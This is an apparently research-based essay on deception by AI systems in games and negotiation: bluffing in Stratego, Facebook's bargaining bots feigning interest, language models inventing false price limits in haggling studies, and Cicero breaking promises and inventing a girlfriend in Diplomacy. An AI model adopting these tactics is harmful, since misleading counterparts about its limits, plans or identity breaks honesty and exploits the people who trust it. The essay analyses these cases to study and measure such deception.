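Ataraxos has more information about what its opponent might think than DeepNash had. Before each move, it uses a separate network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, then simulates how the game might continue. Its inputs also include a rough estimate of what the opponent could infer about each of its own pieces, calculated as if both sides had arranged and moved their pieces at random. This estimate represents how much a piece's history has revealed, though it doesn't model what Niemeijer in particular believed.

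Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to train a program for Hanabi, a card game in which everyone shares one score. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and rely on each other's limited hints. The two-player version averaged a record 24.65 points out of 25. Hanabi's rules forbid false hints, so this is not a test of honesty, but scores that high require players to give their teammates useful information. In Stratego, the same techniques produced pieces that opponents found hard to read. The difference came from the game and its payoffs rather than from any tendency of the method to favour concealment.

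### False ranks and false plans

A bluff in Stratego misrepresents a fact, such as the identity of a piece. Anyone with the full record of the game can check that DeepNash's piece was a Scout throughout the chase. A feint in StarCraft misrepresents a plan, and a replay shows where every unit went, including those the opponent could not see, but not whether the program was ever going to attack.

Suppose a squad walks towards an opponent's western base, the defenders go to meet it, and the main army attacks in the east. The squad may have been a feint, but it may also have been scouting, or it may have begun a real attack and turned back when it met the defenders. Even if it helped the main army, it may not have done so by deceiving the opponent. A human player has to move the camera around the map and can watch only one area closely at a time, so two real attacks may succeed because the player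 cannot manage both.

An experimenter with access to the program could narrow down the explanations by removing the defenders at the moment the squad set out and having the program play on from there many times. If the squad usually attacked the undefended base, the threat was real. If it usually turned back, she could let the program see the whole base from the start, so that it had nothing to scout. If the squad still made the trip, the move would look much more like a feint.

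The gap is smaller for DeepNash's bluffs. The pursuer's rank proves that it was weak, but not that DeepNash moved it because it would look strong. The program randomised between moves, and Perolat and colleagues do not say how often it made similar chases or how often those chases failed. Researchers could test whether the chase depended on the disguise by repeating the position with the Scout already revealed. If it did, DeepNash should stop chasing. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works. But the code for Ataraxos and the records of its games against Niemeijer are public, so researchers could count Ataraxos's bluffs and run the test on it instead.

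## Negotiation bots that feigned interest

People who bargain hide how much they want things, much as Stratego players hide what their pieces are, and they can mislead each other in words as well as in moves. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes programs that learned to bargain in English at Facebook. The programs sometimes asked for items that were worth nothing to them, then gave those items up as though making a concession. The researchers concluded that their programs had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The records include each side's values, so anyone can check that the items were worthless to the program, but it is harder to tell whether asking for them was a tactic.

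### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to divide them. Each player has private point values for the items, and each player's values add up to 10. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10.

The two players exchange messages until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters who gets what. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items they receive. Both score zero if the entries differ or if they give up, which they can do after ten turns. The game is therefore mixed-motive, like haggling over a price.

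Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid workers 15 cents a dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. The pairs reached agreement 80.1% of the time.

### Four versions of the program

The first version was a neural network that imitated people by learning to predict the human dialogues word by word, given one player's values. It wrote fluent English but accepted bad offers too easily.

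For the second version, the researchers trained the imitator further with reinforcement learning. The program bargained with a frozen copy of the imitator in 4,086 simulated conversations. Its reward was its score minus the running average of its scores.

The third version added planning to the imitator. Before each turn, it generated ten possible messages and simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, which it could do because the network had learned to predict both sides' words. It then sent the message with the highest average score. The fourth version combined this planning with reinforcement learning.

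All four then bargained with people, and the researchers told these people that their partners were human too. Failed talks count as zero in the first two columns of scores.

| Version | Program's score | Person's score | Talks ending in agreement | Program's score when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
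| Imitation with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The fourth version scored very well when it reached a deal, and it was the only version to outscore the people it faced. But so many of its negotiations failed that it earned slightly less overall than the plain imitator. Against the plain imitator, it averaged 8.3 points and reached agreement 94.4% of the time.

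The difference comes from the partner the program trained with. The frozen imitator tended to give in when the program repeated a demand, so the program learned through reward to use tactics that worked on a compliant partner. People often preferred scoring nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

### What a worthless book can buy

Lewis and colleagues give an example of feigned interest in which the fourth version of the bot and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball.

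| | Each book (4) | Each hat (2) | Ball (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the program | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The program offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. The person refused this deal, which would have given them 2 points. The program then said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person accepted, scoring 6, and the program scored the maximum of 10.

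The program lost no points by giving up the books, but doing so tripled the points the person stood to get. If the program had opened by asking for just the hats, the person might have accepted, or they might have held out for one hat, which would have left the program with 5 points and the person with 8.

Suppose the person would hold out for a hat, and get it, 40% of the time after an honest opening but only 10% of the time after an apparent concession. The program would average 8 points by opening honestly (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) and 9.5 by first asking for the books. The person's average would fall from 6.8 to 6.2. Like a bluff in poker, the tactic works only while the person doesn't know what the items are worth to the program.

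The tactic is also risky because a greedy opening can drive people away. With these numbers, it no longer raises the bot's average score if it drives away about 16% of the people who would otherwise have made a deal. Given how often talks with the fourth version failed, the tactic may well have lowered that version's score against people, even if it raised its score in training.

The person in this dialogue also misled the program. When they refused the first offer, they said the ball was "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points to them.

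### Whether the program learned to deceive

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no count, so nobody can tell whether the behaviour was systematic, as Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires.

The program may also have been greedy without being strategic. A negotiator that always starts by asking for nearly everything will often ask for things it has no use for and later give some of them up. A second example, from Lewis's slides *Deal of No Deal?*, fits this explanation at least as well. The ball was worth all 10 points to the program, and the other items were worth nothing. The program asked for the ball and two hats, then settled for the ball and one hat. If the hats were only bargaining chips, it had no reason to keep one.

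The tactic could also have come from the human dialogues. Lewis and colleagues write that people were "generally honest" in them, so the imitator would rarely produce a deceptive message. But Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, the company's announcement of the research, calls feigned interest a tactic "that people use regularly". Neither source reports how often it appeared in the data. The planning method could choose only among messages the network already produced. As the researchers say, they did not program the tactic, but the program may have picked it up from people and then used it more because it led to better deals.

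The code and the dialogues are public, so someone could settle much of this by counting how often people and each version of the program asked for a worthless item and later conceded it. If the imitator did this about as often as people and the reward-trained versions did it much more often, the reward would be the likely cause. They could then check whether the program asked for worthless items more often when doing so improved its final deal.

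The fourth version also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. This habit, which Lewis and colleagues list as a language error, may be better evidence that reward can produce misleading messages. The researchers suggest it arose because people in the training dialogues usually wrote such words at the end, when their partners had stopped negotiating. The program's simulated partners would therefore tend to accept whatever followed. Real people noticed the counter-offer and found it frustrating. If this explanation is right, the program learned to signal agreement falsely because doing so worked on its simulated partners.

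Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a skill that requires forming hypotheses about another agent's beliefs. Their program only predicted what its partner would write next, but like the poker programs, it could mislead without a model of what its partner believed.

### Why the programs stopped writing English

The score depended only on the final division, so it did not reward grammatical writing. The human dialogues had tied the programs' words to ordinary meanings, but when the researchers let reinforcement learning update both programs at once, each adapted to the other's odd habits. If one program began repeating a word and the other responded in a way that led to a good deal, training could strengthen both behaviors. Lewis's slides include lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me to me".

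It is unclear how much these lines meant. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as an efficient shorthand and translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) says the programs were "hardly speaking in a language". Lewis and colleagues report that the wording diverged from human language but do not report testing what it conveyed.

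The researchers dealt with the problem in two ways. They froze one of the two programs as an imitator of people, so the other had to keep using words the imitator would respond to. They also added a round of training on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. This kept the messages readable, although the reward-trained program still predicted human wording slightly less well than the imitator did.

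The June 2017 research paper and Facebook's announcement both described the drift and the decision to freeze one program. Weeks later, newspapers reported these events as an emergency. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) reported that Facebook had "abandoned an experiment" after its programs began using a language only they understood.

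Kahn, who interviewed Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, explains that the researchers changed the training because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people, and then continued their work. Facebook did not shut the programs down out of fear. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* reports that Mark Wilson, who wrote an early article about the garbled exchanges, also understood that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots. The programs earned nothing by hiding their meaning from the researchers, so the drift in their language was neither an attempt at secrecy nor a case of deception.

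### Language models bargaining over price

Lewis and colleagues' networks learned to write from a few thousand short dialogues. Current language models have learned from vast amounts of human text and can bargain without special training. Researchers have begun to measure how often these models mislead when they bargain.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate with one another in cases adapted from business-school courses. Each side knew only its own payoffs and what it would get if the talks failed. The researchers used another language model to identify lies and checked its judgements against those of human annotators. The lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for Grok 4.

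Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in negotiations over several issues to 50.4% in haggling over price, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments about price rely on claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival offers. Price haggling is also zero-sum once a deal is certain, so honesty cannot help the two sides find a trade that benefits both.

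Negotiators that lied more than the other side tended to do slightly better. In 3,270 deals covering several issues, a one-standard-deviation increase in how much more one side lied than the other was associated with that side getting about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus, which is what the two sides gain together by making a deal. Lying may not be the cause, because models that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways.

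In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) directly tested the effect of training for profit. A buyer and a seller haggle over something cheap, such as a bag of rice. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum, and these limits always leave room for a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and an offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of their offers.

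In one game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could sell a loaf of bread at a profit for anything above $1.32. It told the buyer "I can't go below $2.30" and sold the loaf at that price. The buyer would have paid up to $2.64, so the seller took 98 cents of the $1.32 surplus. Carson might not call this a lie, because hardened negotiators expect such claims, but the statement contradicts the limit in the model's instructions.

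A language model rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading without strictly lying and 2 is withholding information. In games where one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own, the informed side's average score ranged from 1.01 to 1.26 across five untrained models. These averages do not show what share of messages were lies.

The informed side also got the smaller share of the surplus, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts. Informed sellers misled the uninformed buyers but still took only 28% to 42%, because they made concessions towards the buyers' low opening offers.

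Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its share of the surplus. They used two algorithms to train it as a buyer or as a seller against a fixed, untrained partner that did not know its limit. Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus and its honesty score by about 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the algorithm, and lowered its honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72 points. The more aggressive seller's average price was above its buyers' maximum, so they lost money on average. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points with this seller.

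The fall in honesty scores does not necessarily mean that the trained models lied more. In an example from a related experiment, in which one model learned to play both roles, the seller's opening message barely changed after training. Both versions offered a bag of salt at "a fair price", but the seller asked for $5.50 before training and $7.00 afterwards. In the later negotiation, the buyer paid $6.50, above its limit of $6.17. The seller's honesty rating fell from 2 to 0 despite the similar wording, so the judge seems to have been reacting to the prices. Calling an extortionate price fair is misleading, but it is different from inventing a false minimum. Profit training clearly made the models drive harder bargains, but there is weaker evidence that it made their statements less truthful.

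## Cicero in Diplomacy: honest design and broken promises

Facebook's negotiation programs drifted away from English when reward was used to train their wording. Five years later the company, by then called Meta, built Cicero to play Diplomacy and did not use reward to train its wording. One part of Cicero learned to write messages by imitating people, and another learned which moves score well. Meta linked the two so that Cicero's messages would match its plans. Cicero still broke promises to people who had trusted it, and researchers disagree about whether it lied to them.

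### Seven powers and no binding deals

Diplomacy is set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players compete for control of the continent as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules that Cicero played under. The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centres that the players try to capture with armies and fleets.

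Each turn, a player gives every unit one order. The unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit's move or defence, and a fleet can carry an army across the sea. All units are equally strong, so an attack by one army on another usually fails unless a second unit supports it. The supporting unit can belong to another player, and players can rarely make progress without help from others.

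Before each turn, players negotiate in private pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. Meta AI notes on its page about the game that agreements are not binding, so players can misrepresent their plans and make deals with both sides. If Germany promises to support an English attack but sends its fleet into English waters instead, England finds out only when the orders take effect. Diplomacy therefore meets all three conditions under which misleading others can help a player: players act on what they believe about each other, their interests conflict, and their orders are secret.

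The scoring can also reward betrayal. A player who controls 18 supply centres wins and takes the whole score. In Cicero's games, if nobody had won by the end of game year 1908, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centres.

Suppose two allies hold eight centres each, and the other five players hold six, four, four, two and two. Each ally would get 31% of the score. If one of them takes two centres from the other on the last turn, the attacker's share rises to 47% and the victim's falls to 17%. The victim has no turn left to retaliate. Betraying an ally early is riskier, because the victim can spend the remaining years fighting back.

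### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, published by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in December 2022, describes how Cicero worked. The team included Noam Brown, who had built Libratus and Pluribus, and Mike Lewis, lead author on the negotiation research. Cicero wrote each message in five steps.

1. It predicted what each of the other players would do, based on the board and its conversations with them.
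2. It chose the moves for its own units that would score best against those predictions.
3. It listed the moves that the person it was writing to might plausibly make, and picked the ones that would help Cicero most.
4. A dialogue model wrote candidate messages to fit both sets of moves, which together form the "intent".
5. Filters discarded unsuitable messages, and Cicero sent one of those that remained.

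Cicero recalculated its intents every time it sent or received a message. At the end of the turn, it played its most recent plan.

The dialogue model began as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on internet text. Meta then trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games people played on the website webDiplomacy. It learned to predict each message from the conversation so far, the state of the board, the sender's skill rating and the intent. During play, Meta set the rating to the top level so Cicero would imitate strong players.

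The planner could not rely on self-play alone. Cicero needed human allies, and programs that train only with each other can develop odd habits, as the negotiation programs did. Meta had seen the same problem in a version of Diplomacy without messages, where a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player games did badly in games with several people.

Cicero's planner used an algorithm called piKL to keep its predictions close to human play. The algorithm starts with an imitation model's estimate of how likely a person would be to make each move, given the board and the conversation. It multiplies each estimate by exp(v/λ), where v is the move's expected score, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Lowering λ shifts the prediction from human habits towards the moves that score best.

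Suppose France has promised peace, and the imitation model gives a 95% chance that it will keep the promise and a 5% chance that it will attack. Attacking would raise France's expected share of the score by 2 percentage points, or 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 6%, but if λ is 0.01, it rises to 28%. Cicero used a range of values for λ to allow for both players who follow habit and players who calculate. During play, it gave less weight to a promise when the other player stood to gain by breaking it, and it had no separate lie detector.

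Cicero learned to estimate expected scores through reinforcement learning, playing against copies of itself while piKL kept their play close to that of humans. The copies did not send each other messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation.

### What the honesty measures covered

Meta had a practical reason to want Cicero to be honest. In a Reddit Q&A, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that the best Diplomacy players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* also reports that honesty is more common and more useful among experts than in casual games. But the human games that Cicero learned from included plenty of lies.

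These lies created a problem for training. To learn to write messages that fit a plan, the dialogue model needed examples of the two paired together, but the records showed only players' messages and later moves. If a player promised to support an ally and then attacked, pairing the promise with the attack would teach the model to write friendly messages when the plan was to attack.

Meta dealt with this by training a separate intent model to label each message with the moves it implied. Before training it, the researchers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, based on the estimated likelihood that a player would begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The intent model then labelled every message as though both players had agreed to what it said and meant it, so a false promise of support was paired with a plan to give support. On a small test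 set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

Meta trained only the model that labelled Cicero's messages on a "truthful" subset of the data. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on this subset, but the dialogue model learned from the full set, including the lies. The labels were meant to stop it from learning when to lie.

The other main measure, applied during play, was to base each message on the moves Cicero was currently planning to make that turn. Diplomacy experts judged messages that the dialogue model wrote in 126 situations and found that 93% were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that wasn't given the planned moves. A filter then checked for messages that would make Cicero's planned moves seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of the 20 that contradicted the plan.

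These measures were meant to make Cicero's statements match its plans when it made them, but they left several gaps.

Meta designed Cicero to withhold information when disclosing it would hurt its play. Telling a neighbour about a planned attack, for example, would be honest but would ruin the attack. Cicero filtered its messages by estimating, for each of eight candidates, how the recipient would respond and how well its own plan would then score. If the scores differed enough, it discarded the three worst messages. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce "rock" before playing it.

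Cicero's promises about later turns were based on even less planning, because the planner chose moves only for the current turn. For future turns, the intent contained moves that an imitation model predicted a person would make. When Cicero proposed a lasting alliance, it had not calculated whether it would benefit from keeping the alliance.

Cicero could also change its plan after making a promise, and it had no procedure for telling the other player. It had only a weak incentive to keep its promises. When choosing its moves, it added λ ln(p) to each option's expected score, where p is the imitation model's probability that a person would choose that option after the same conversation. Promising peace raised p for peaceful moves, which gave them a small advantage.

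Meta set λ to 0.003 for this step. In the earlier example, where the imitation model gives a 95% chance of peace and a 5% chance of an attack, the advantage of keeping the peace is 0.003 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 0.009. Cicero would therefore attack if it expected to gain more than about 0.9 percentage points of the total score. For comparison, the average player gets 14.3%.

Cicero also did not account for most of the later consequences of breaking a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the rest of the game. The part that estimated future scores did not take messages into account, so it gave a position the same value whether Cicero had reached it by breaking a promise or had never made one.

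### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, and sent 5,277 messages. The games were fast, with five minutes of negotiation each turn.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

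Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing a program. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but Meta did not reveal which player was Cicero until the study had ended. Brown and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to test whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known program differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

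Players also could not see each other's usernames during a game, so someone Cicero betrayed could not easily recognise Cicero in the next one. Betrayal therefore had fewer consequences than it would among people who play together regularly.

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero had reached human-level performance while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

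### The North Sea, the truce and the girlfriend

Park and colleagues examined the transcripts of Cicero's games and found what they call numerous examples of deception that Meta's paper had not reported. Their main example is from game 438141, in which Cicero played France.

1. Cicero asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and they agreed to invade it.
2. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea.
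3. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany to go ahead, adding that England thought it had France's support.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then quickly suggested to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished first, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia. It broke the agreement by attacking. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

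The dialogue model that wrote this explanation received only the planned moves, not the planner's reasons for them. Its training data included many excuses by human players for betraying an ally, and the explanation was probably a good imitation of one. The planner might have predicted a Russian attack, but the explanation is not evidence that it did.

In the third incident, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest it may have helped Cicero by making the player more likely to trust it as a human.

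The remark was false, but there is little reason to think it was strategic. Intents covered only moves, so no plan guided what Cicero said about its personal life. Brown and colleagues report that the dialogue model often made up personal details because people chat about their lives in the training games. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to reduce this, but the block missed the remark about a girlfriend. The remark was not a lie by the definition used here, because Cicero had no record of its personal life that the remark could contradict. It is closer to a language model repeating a common misconception, which Park and colleagues also count as deception.

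### A lie, a change of plan or a borrowed phrase

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero planned to deceive England from the start. In their view, a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea messages, because Cicero offered to defend England only after it had agreed with Germany to betray England.

Meta had given a different account of Cicero's broken promises before the survey appeared. Mike Lewis wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". MetaAI_Official said that Cicero might change its mind about its moves and so did not always do what it had discussed, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

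The order of the messages does not settle the matter, because Cicero recalculated its plan after every message. It could have planned to invade when it wrote to Germany, to defend when it wrote to England, and to invade again a moment later. This is more plausible because, before planning a message, Cicero added to its options at least one that a person might choose after that conversation. While it was talking to England, that option could well have been to defend England.

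A third possibility is that Cicero's promises imitated strong players and did not express a plan. The dialogue model had learned which sentences such players write in a given position, so "I'll support you" may simply have been what one would write to England at that moment. This explanation fits the invented girlfriend best. It is also plausible for promises about future turns, because the future moves in the intent came from imitation. It is less convincing for promises about the current turn, since the experts found that these messages usually matched the plan.

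A log of Cicero's intents would help to separate these explanations of the North Sea messages.

| Explanation | Plan on record when Cicero promised to defend England | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Leave England undefended | Did the promise score better than other candidate messages because it left England exposed? |
| Change of plan | Defend England | Did the plan change before Cicero wrote to Germany again? |
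| Borrowed phrase | Either | Does the dialogue model write the promise about as often whichever plan it receives? |

Meta's tests suggest that some messages contradicted the plan. If 2% of messages had this fault before filtering, as in the test of 1,013 messages, and the filter caught 65% of them, about 0.7% would remain, or roughly 37 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league. The estimate is rough because the test used an earlier version of Cicero. But someone searching the transcripts for contradictions should expect to find some, even if the system mostly worked as Meta intended.

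Whichever explanation is right, Meta's defence is too narrow. Even if Cicero sincerely planned to defend England when it promised to, it later told Germany, which was about to benefit, that England still believed the promise. The dialogue model could read all of Cicero's conversations, so it had the information needed to correct England's mistake. A person who told Germany but not England would have deceived England by staying silent.

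Park and colleagues' evidence is weaker on how often Cicero broke its promises. They say that it "systematically betrayed its allies" when alliances stopped being useful, but they support this with selected examples, not a count of promises kept and broken. Cicero's design supports their claim better, because it compared the benefits of keeping and breaking its word every time it planned a move, so it would tend to make the same choice again given the same position and conversation.

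### What Cicero could have learned from reward

Cicero's dialogue model was never rewarded for winning. Meta trained it to predict what people had written and did not adjust it according to the results of its games. If it lied, it was copying people or failing to follow the intent it was given, rather than lying because it had learned that this helped it win.

The parts of Cicero that learned from reward never exchanged messages in training. They could learn that attacking a neighbour's undefended border was advantageous, but not that a friendly message would persuade the neighbour to leave it undefended. Brown, answering for the team as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero always tried to maximise its own score, with a penalty for departing from human-like play. Maximising its score is enough to explain why Cicero broke promises, but it does not explain why Cicero made them.

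Reward also indirectly affected what Cicero said, because the filter for damaging disclosures used expected scores learned through self-play. The filter favoured messages that led to a good result for Cicero, on the assumption that Cicero would carry out its plan and that the recipient would not know the plan. If Cicero was planning an attack, a message that kept the victim's army elsewhere would score well. The filter did not train the dialogue model, but it could still make Cicero more likely to send misleading messages.

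This effect was probably modest. Meta expected the filter to apply about 15% of the time, and when it did, it removed only three of the eight candidate messages. Cicero then chose at random from the rest. The filter for contradictions also helped screen out outright lies. Together, the two filters favoured messages that were consistent with the plan but did not reveal it.

Cicero also steered people through the moves it suggested. It looked for moves that the other player might accept and proposed whichever was best for Cicero. The proposal could still be honest and help both sides. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, persuaded Turkey to change its plans by pointing out better targets.

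Cicero broke promises because one part of it stated the current plan and another changed the plan whenever a better one appeared. Neither part needed to be dishonest. Diplomacy rewards players for abandoning some agreements, so a program that maximises its score will abandon them unless something makes doing so disadvantageous. János Kramár and colleagues tried binding contracts as one remedy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (2022).

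### Cicero against people who knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Cicero and people broke commitments. The study ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. The human players knew that some of their opponents were programs. They recorded their planned moves before each round of talks, and marked their own lies and any messages they received that they thought were lies. Cicero and the human players sent 27,665 messages in total.

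A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. For each country, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than the human players did. The difference was large for Austria (7.9 centres to 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

To find broken commitments, the researchers used a program that translated each message into the moves it promised, then compared these with the moves the sender made. They counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they had not originally planned.

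| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero played well because it had seen a lot of Diplomacy and knew what moves to make, but struggled to be convincing or duplicitous.

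The evidence that Cicero was less deceptive is weaker than these rates suggest. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game as a person, which lowers its rate per message. Per player per game, the detector found about 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people. The detector was also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, experts agreed with only 20 of the 39 broken commitments it reported, and found 8 that it had missed.

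The detector also looked only at moves in the current turn and could not detect false offers of alliance. It therefore left out many human lies, which often concern relationships, and Cicero's promises about later turns, where its words were least connected to its plans. Because the detector compared messages with final moves, it could not distinguish a lie from a change of plan. The researchers recorded 2,632 of Cicero's intents but used them to measure persuasion. Comparing those intents with Cicero's promises would be a first step toward the test needed for the North Sea dispute.

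People reported lying to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2.0%).

Human players also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of what Cicero did, because players were bad at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies themselves.

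Distrust could also explain some of Cicero's difficulty in persuading people. By the end of a game, players were good at telling which opponents were programs. They may have ignored suggestions from Cicero that they would have accepted from a person. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where its opponents assumed it was human.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether Cicero needed language to win. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, they let three of the seven copies send messages and kept the other four silent. In some games, the three could write freely. In others, they could send only messages about moves, or the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

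Copies of Cicero restricted to messages about moves did not gain measurably more supply centres than copies that sent random messages. The estimated gain was 0.2 centres, with a 95% range from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

This suggests that Cicero's strength came mainly from its moves. It also casts doubt on Park and colleagues' claim, which they did not test, that repeated deception helped Cicero to its large victory in game 438141. But copies of Cicero are a poor substitute for people, because they were the hardest players for Cicero to persuade. A false promise that has no effect on a copy might still lead a trusting person to leave the North Sea undefended. The researchers proposed five to ten further games in which a Cicero limited to messages about moves would play against people.

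## Experiments that change the payoffs and watch honesty change

Cicero, the poker programs and Facebook's bargaining programs each learned to play for one kind of score, so their records cannot show whether the same program would have been more honest if honesty had scored better. A few experiments test this by keeping the learner roughly the same and changing what earns it points. In simple learners, honesty depended closely on how it was rewarded. Language models fit this pattern less well, and in one experiment models that shared a goal sent more deceptive messages than models that competed.

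### Robots that lit up away from the food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved simulated robots that could help or mislead each other with a blue light. Groups of ten robots searched a 3 m × 3 m arena that held a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Switching on the blue light carried no penalty, and the other robots could see it. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its own place.

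The robots did not learn during their lives. Each robot's genes were thirty numbers that set the strength of the connections from its sensors to its tracks and its light. These numbers were random in the first generation. Over 500 generations, the researchers recombined and mutated the genes of the most successful fifth of the population to produce each new generation. Selection therefore had the same role as reward in reinforcement learning.

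The researchers put robots in groups of ten, made up of either clones or unrelated robots. They bred the next generation from either the robots with the best individual scores or all the robots in the best-scoring groups. A robot that guides clones to food helps copies of its own genes, and when groups compete as a whole, a robot benefits if the others in its group eat. Helping is a pure loss only for unrelated robots selected on their individual scores.

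Each of the four combinations ran 20 times from a new random start. In three of them, the robots scored better than control groups with no working lights. Among clones selected by group score, for example, 12 populations lit up near the food and approached blue lights. The other eight lit up near the poison, and seven of those avoided blue lights.

By contrast, unrelated robots selected on their individual scores tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations. In 17 of the 20, the robots still approached blue lights. These groups scored worse than control groups that could not signal.

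Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots kept approaching a light that led them away from food because blue light had been a sign of food in the early generations. Those robots lit up at random but gathered at the food, so most of the blue light was there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Once most robots did so, a robot could thin out the crowd at the food by lighting up somewhere else. Two findings support this account. Robots that the researchers forced to light up at random also evolved to approach blue light, and in the deceptive populations the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

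This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the payoffs. The arena, sensors and network size stayed the same, and changing who reproduced turned a helpful signal into a misleading one. The same pattern appeared in 20 separate populations, whereas the evidence on DeepNash consists of three selected games. As in poker, the deception did not depend on a model of others' beliefs.

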